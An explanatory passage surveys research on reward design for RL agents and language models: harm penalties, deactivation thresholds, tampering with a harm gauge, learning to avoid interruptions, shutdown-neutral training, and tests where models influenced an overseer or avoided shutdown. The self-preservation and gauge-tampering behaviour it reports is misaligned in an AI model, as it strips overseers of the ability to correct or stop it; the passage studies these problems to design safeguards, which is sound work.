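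Damage, damage signals and feelings don't always occur together in people either. Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, cites strokes that destroy brain tissue painlessly and amputees who feel pain in a missing limb. He proposes that feelings are good or bad only in systems that must act to keep themselves going and that register changes in their condition through internal signals. This would exclude language models and externally powered machines. None of the experiments above tests this hypothesis. A negative reward, a damage input or a negative "well-being" score is evidence about how an agent learns and behaves, but doesn't establish whether it feels anything.

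### Homeostatic reward

Animals keep body temperature, energy and other internal variables within a narrow range. Homeostatic reinforcement learning applies the same idea to reward. Balduzzi describes the standard version, which rewards a reduction in the distance from a set point:

reward = k × (distance before the step − distance after it),

where k sets how much one unit of distance matters. If a battery's set point is 60 and k is 1, charging it from 50 to 55 gives a reward of 5. Letting it fall back to 50 gives −5.

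A deactivation threshold, by contrast, has no direct effect until the agent crosses it. Suppose harm in the two-place example is heat, with a set point of 0. A hot step adds one unit and a cool step removes one, if there is any to remove. With a threshold of 5 and no homeostatic reward, the agent takes four hot steps and then alternates between the cool and hot places for the rest of its run. This keeps its heat at 3 or 4 units, where one unexpected burst could deactivate it.

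If the designer adds a homeostatic reward with k between 1 and 20 and keeps the discount factor at 0.9, the agent alternates from the start and never goes above 1 unit. It collects the same long-run task reward, an average of 2 per step, while staying much further from the threshold. With k below 1, the agent still runs close to the threshold, and with k above 20, it never enters the hot place.

The range is wide because the agent recovers most of the penalty when it cools down. Heating up by one unit gives a reward of −k, and cooling down on the next step gives k, which is worth 0.9k after discounting, so the brief rise in heat reduces the return by only 0.1k. In general, rewarding changes in distance has the same effect on the agent's choices as penalizing it by k × (1 − γ) for each unit of distance after every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same rise in heat would reduce the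 return by only 0.01k, so a designer who wants to prevent brief overheating needs a larger k or a separate penalty.

The agent regains the lost reward only if the harm can heal. If a hot step wears down a bearing permanently, the distance from the set point never shrinks. The homeostatic reward then works like the constant harm penalty described earlier, and the agent has nothing to gain from resting.

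As with missed duties, the choice between a reward and a penalty affects how attractive deactivation is. An agent with four units of heat can still earn 4k by cooling down, but only if its run continues. A penalty of k per unit of heat at every step would give it a reason to end the run early.

Hu (2026), in *Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors*, combines a reward for changes in internal state with a threshold that ends the run. The simulated agents have a physical condition and a social standing, each between 0 and 100. Neither has a set point, so higher is always better. The reward is the change in each variable, multiplied by a weight that rises from 1.0 at levels of 70 or more to 1.8 below 10. If a variable essential to survival reaches 0, the run ends with an extra penalty of 20.

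A fall from 90 to 85 therefore gives a penalty of 5, while a fall from 14 to 9 gives a penalty of 9. The weight depends on the level after the change, so falling from 12 to 8 gives a penalty of 7.2, but climbing back gives a reward of only 6. Unlike the simple homeostatic reward, this one gives a net penalty for some round trips even without discounting, and the agent has a growing reason to be careful long before its level reaches 0.

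Stronger signals near the threshold didn't always produce useful caution. In Hu's most dangerous environment, agents that depended on dominance for their social standing chose "learned helplessness" about 15% of the time, refusing to commit to any action because the penalties all looked too high. They never chose it in the two milder environments. Agents that depended on helping others didn't choose it in any environment, so the level of danger alone can't explain the response.

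## How agents come to treat shutdown and their own harm gauge

A deactivation rule gives the agent a reason to stay active, because deactivation would end its future reward. The agent can stay active by avoiding harm, as the designer intended, but it can also alter the reading that the software compares with the threshold, or prevent the switch-off itself. A reward-maximising agent will use whichever method sacrifices the least reward.

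Suppose the two-place agent, with a threshold of 5 and a discount factor of 0.9, gains an extra action that gives no reward and resets its harm count to zero. Its best policy is then to take four hot steps, reset the count and repeat the cycle forever. This raises its value from 16.88 to 25.19. The agent never reaches the threshold, so it is never shut down, but it takes four units of real harm every five steps, and the total grows without limit.

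A penalty of more than about 5.2 for each reset would restore the old policy. A larger deactivation penalty would not, because the agent avoids deactivation either way. When the agent can't be sure of avoiding deactivation, a larger deactivation penalty makes the problem worse. If an agent faces a 10% chance of deactivation and would lose future reward worth 9, removing that risk is worth 0.9 to it. Adding a deactivation penalty of 100 raises that value to 10.9, so the agent will give up about twelve times as much reward to remove the risk by any available means. A harm penalty creates a similar incentive to alter the gauge's reading, because the software bases the penalty on measured harm.

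### Tampering with a bounded internal reward

One possible safeguard is to limit how much reward the agent can get from an internal signal. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving* with a form of homeostatic reward. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid within 640 steps. Reaching the goal on step t gave a reward of 1 − 0.9 × t/640, so an agent that took 17 steps received about 0.98.

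The agent also had three needs: to explore, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need started at 0.5, grew a little at every step and fell when the agent took the matching action. The internal reward was the fall in the sum of the squared needs, so it was negative when the sum rose. Over a run, the total internal reward equalled the starting sum minus the final sum, so it could never exceed the starting sum of 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

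Metoyer then gave the agent an action that reset all three needs to zero. Using it on the first step earned the full 0.75, but this gave the agent no good reason to abandon the task. A run that missed the goal could earn at most 0.75 in total, while the best routes to the goal, which used the reset once or twice, earned at least 1.46 on each of 200 sample layouts.

Agents trained with PPO mostly failed anyway. Across four settings, 2 of 80 training runs solved the task with the reset available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, the figures were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20. Metoyer then charged the agent for each reset in one of the settings of the first task:

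| Price per reset | Training runs that solved the task | Share of steps spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

Metoyer had predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would succeed with a reset penalty of 0.1. All 20 did, although they learned more slowly than agents without the reset action. He calculated that on a smaller grid, the best policy would stop using the reset once the penalty passed 0.0114. He tested penalties of 0.01, just below that level, and 0.1, well above it, but none in between.

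The failing agents used the reset less than half as often as an agent choosing at random among the seven actions, which would use it on 14% of steps. Their behaviour stayed close to random, and they never learned the task. Metoyer suggests that an almost random agent resets its needs often enough to collect nearly all the internal reward, and that these frequent small rewards drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. He didn't test this explanation, and he used only one learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings.

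The internal signal helped until the agent could control it. In the same setting, 11 of 20 runs succeeded with the task reward alone, and all 20 succeeded when the signal was added without a reset.

#### What this means for harm counts

The experiment had no harm count and no deactivation, so it is only indirect evidence of how agents treat them. It shows that capping the reward from a signal doesn't guarantee that a learning agent will keep to its task.

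A harm count could create a stronger incentive to tamper. In Metoyer's grid, the best policy still solved the task, so a better learning algorithm might have removed the problem. In the two-place example with a reset, a better algorithm would learn to tamper sooner, because the best policy is to tamper forever. Each reset allows four more hot steps, and the reward from those steps has no cap.

The penalty worked partly because Metoyer knew which action was tampering and could penalise every use of it. A designer can't penalise changes to the gauge's reading that the software doesn't identify. A separate measurement of harm, outside the agent's control, would help to reveal such changes.

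### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid a human supervisor's intervention. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Trips outside average 0.5, ignoring travel time, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designer wanted it to fetch boxes.

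"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy that forces it to take different actions. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns the policy that would be best without further interruptions.

Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in one term:

Q-learning target = reward + γ × value of the best next action

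Sarsa target = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken.

Suppose the best next action has a value of 2, but half the time a supervisor forces the agent to take one with a value of 1. Q-learning uses 2 every time, so the interruptions don't affect its estimate. Sarsa uses the value of the action taken, which averages 1.5, so it lowers its estimate of any action that leads to this state, and the agent may start to avoid the state. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and show that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

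The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. Interruptions can become almost certain over time, but only if this happens slowly enough for that exploration to continue. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which permanent deactivation rules out.

Q-learning also loses this protection if the software records a stop as a true termination. The software did this in Pronovost and colleagues' Lunar Lander experiment, and the policy learned to avoid stops.

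Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, correct a common explanation of the difference between the two algorithms. Sarsa is "on-policy", which means that it evaluates the policy it is following, while Q-learning is "off-policy" and can learn about a better policy than the one it follows. Langlois and Everitt show that this distinction doesn't determine how an algorithm responds to interruptions:

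| Learning method | Effect of interruptions |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | Ignores them |
| Sarsa, with the next action drawn from the agent's own policy | Ignores them |
| Sarsa, with the next action actually carried out | Can learn to avoid states where they are likely |
| Direct search for the policy with the highest total reward | Can also learn to choose actions that don't trigger them |

Both versions of Sarsa are on-policy, but only one ignores interruptions. A designer therefore needs to check which action enters the learning target.

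### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) try to train agents that have no preference about when they are shut down. The agent should prefer the run with more reward when the runs are the same length, and choose at random between runs of different lengths.

Their agents collect coins in small grids. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown by a few steps. The agent plays the same grid 32 times in a row and can't remember its earlier rounds. Its reward for a coin is

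λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (value of the coin / most the agent could collect in a run of this length).

Here i is the current round number, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same run length, and k is the number of run lengths available. The constant λ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press a button and reach a coin worth 4 in a long run. An ordinary reward would favour the long run. Dividing each coin's value by the most the agent could collect in a run of that length makes both coins worth 1. If λ is 0.9 and the agent chose the long run in the first two rounds, the third-round reward is 0.9 for the long run and 1.11 for the short one. The agent would do well to alternate, but it can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose each length half the time and collect the most valuable coin for that length.

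#### Results in grids and language models

The team measured usefulness as the share of available coins the agent collected, given the run length it chose. Neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often. The table shows results on grids and prompts that the agents had not seen in training. A2C and PPO are learning algorithms. The language model was Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that answered multiple-choice questions about similar grids.

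| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, neutral reward | Neutrality, neutral reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Agents trained with the ordinary reward had a neutrality of 0 in every case. They were more useful than the neutral agents on the training grids but less useful on new ones, perhaps because random choices kept those agents from memorising particular grids.

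In another test, the language model could influence a human overseer to avoid being shut down. The ordinary model did this in 91 of 100 scenarios and the neutral one in 47, a large reduction but close to the 50 expected from choosing at random.

The theory behind the proposal predicts a better result. Thornley, a member of the team, argues that under certain further conditions a neutral agent will treat its chances of shutdown as fixed. Suppose a run is equally likely to be short, with 2 coins available, or long, with 10. The agent could give up 1 coin to raise the chance of a long run to 90%. An ordinary agent would do so, because its average would rise from 6 coins to 8.2. An agent that treats the chances as fixed would refuse, because it would get 1 coin instead of 2 in a short run and 9 instead of 10 in a long one.

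In the overseer test, the option that preserved oversight gave more reward for a given run length, so an agent that reasoned this way should always have chosen it. The 47% result suggests the training had not produced this reasoning. Cullen and colleagues plan to test for it directly in settings where outcomes are uncertain.

#### The cost of neutrality

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that neutrality can badly reduce performance. If a short run offers 2 coins and a long one offers 100, a neutral agent chooses between them at random and collects 51 coins on average instead of 100. It still gets a perfect score for usefulness, because the measure only compares runs of the same length. The number of lost coins has no upper limit. As a share of the best possible total, the loss can't exceed half with two equally likely lengths, but it can approach 90% with ten.

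Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. That person ignores how not paying affects his chance of going to jail.

Cullen and colleagues had addressed this concern in April, two months before Thorstad raised it. They acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday meaning. An agent would have to prefer the longer run to collect the most coins overall, and they consider such an agent liable to resist shutdown. They also expect, but have not yet tested, that neutral agents will be useful in the everyday sense when outcomes are uncertain, because these agents would work like people who were sure they couldn't affect their chance of dying.

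The case for having an agent treat its running time as fixed is strongest when people or circumstances decide how long it runs. A delivery robot that works until its operator goes home loses little by treating that time as fixed. An agent loses more when running longer is part of doing its job well. For example, a robot that treated its running time as fixed would have no reason to recharge unless a low battery also slowed its work.

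The two sides also disagree about how much protection is necessary. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares about what people want could take a shutdown request as evidence that continuing would be harmful, and so comply. Cullen and colleagues intend neutrality as a backstop for agents that have learned the wrong goals and might not care what people want.

### Avoiding damage while accepting shutdown

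Making an agent indifferent to losing its future reward also stops a deactivation threshold from deterring it. If the two-place agent learns from deactivation as though the run had continued, it values staying in the hot place at 30 and stays there until the threshold ends its run. Similarly, an agent that is neutral about run length has no reason to avoid harm that only shortens its run.

Langlois and Everitt point out that a damaged motor, like a supervisor's override, can make a robot carry out a different movement from the one its policy chose. Algorithms that ignore changes to their actions ignore both, so they don't learn to avoid this kind of damage.

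Separate signals can resolve much of this. A harm penalty above 2 keeps the two-place agent in the cool place even if it is indifferent to deactivation, because it receives the penalty when the harm occurs. The designer can also record the two kinds of changed action differently. For an override, the software would record the action the supervisor imposed, so that Q-learning ignores the intervention. For a worn motor, it would record the robot's command and treat the faulty movement as the result, so that the robot learns how much the wear reduces its reward.

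This separation has limits. The harm penalty still gives the agent a reason to lower the gauge's reading. A large penalty for unavoidable harm can also make shutdown attractive. In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson propose using this effect deliberately by making shutdown an agent's only final goal, though they warn that the agent might come to value the shutdown button itself. People also often stop a machine because it is causing harm, so the harm signal and the stop signal tend to occur together. A neural network that learns to avoid the harm could therefore also learn to avoid the person who stops it.

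### Language models in a simulated danger

Some evidence about self-preservation comes from language models that never received a deactivation penalty. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave eight models a text description of a grid world and told them to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. In one version, the route crossed poison, and the prompt warned that an agent stepping on it would soon die. The table shows how often the models complied.

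| Model | Poisoned route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 33% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 50% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models pick up survival-oriented habits from human writing. However, all the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per model and condition. Two successes in six trials are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 78%. Many of the models that always complied also probably died before reaching the treasure, since they advanced only 6.7 squares on average on the poisoned route, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe one.

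A model could also have refused for reasons unrelated to survival. The instruction was to collect the treasure, which an agent that dies on the way cannot do. A model that stopped at the edge of the poison may have judged the task impossible, or may have continued the story as a human character would.

Small changes in wording can have large effects on such behaviour. In a separate test, two agents were running out of energy and could attack each other to get more. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, but in only 17% after Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence saying it was a player in a simulation game. Thorstad discusses a similar result from Schlatter and colleagues, who warned thirteen models that requesting the next maths problem would shut them down. Three models avoided shutdown in 88 to 95% of trials. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less in two of these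 three, but only to 72% in the third.

Unlike a described danger, a trained penalty changes the agent's policy over many runs, in proportion to the reward lost. In the poison test, dying did not reduce the models' reward or change how they would act in the next trial. The differences between models are therefore not evidence of how any of them would respond to a deactivation penalty. To measure that, researchers would have to train copies of the same model with different penalties and give them the same choice.
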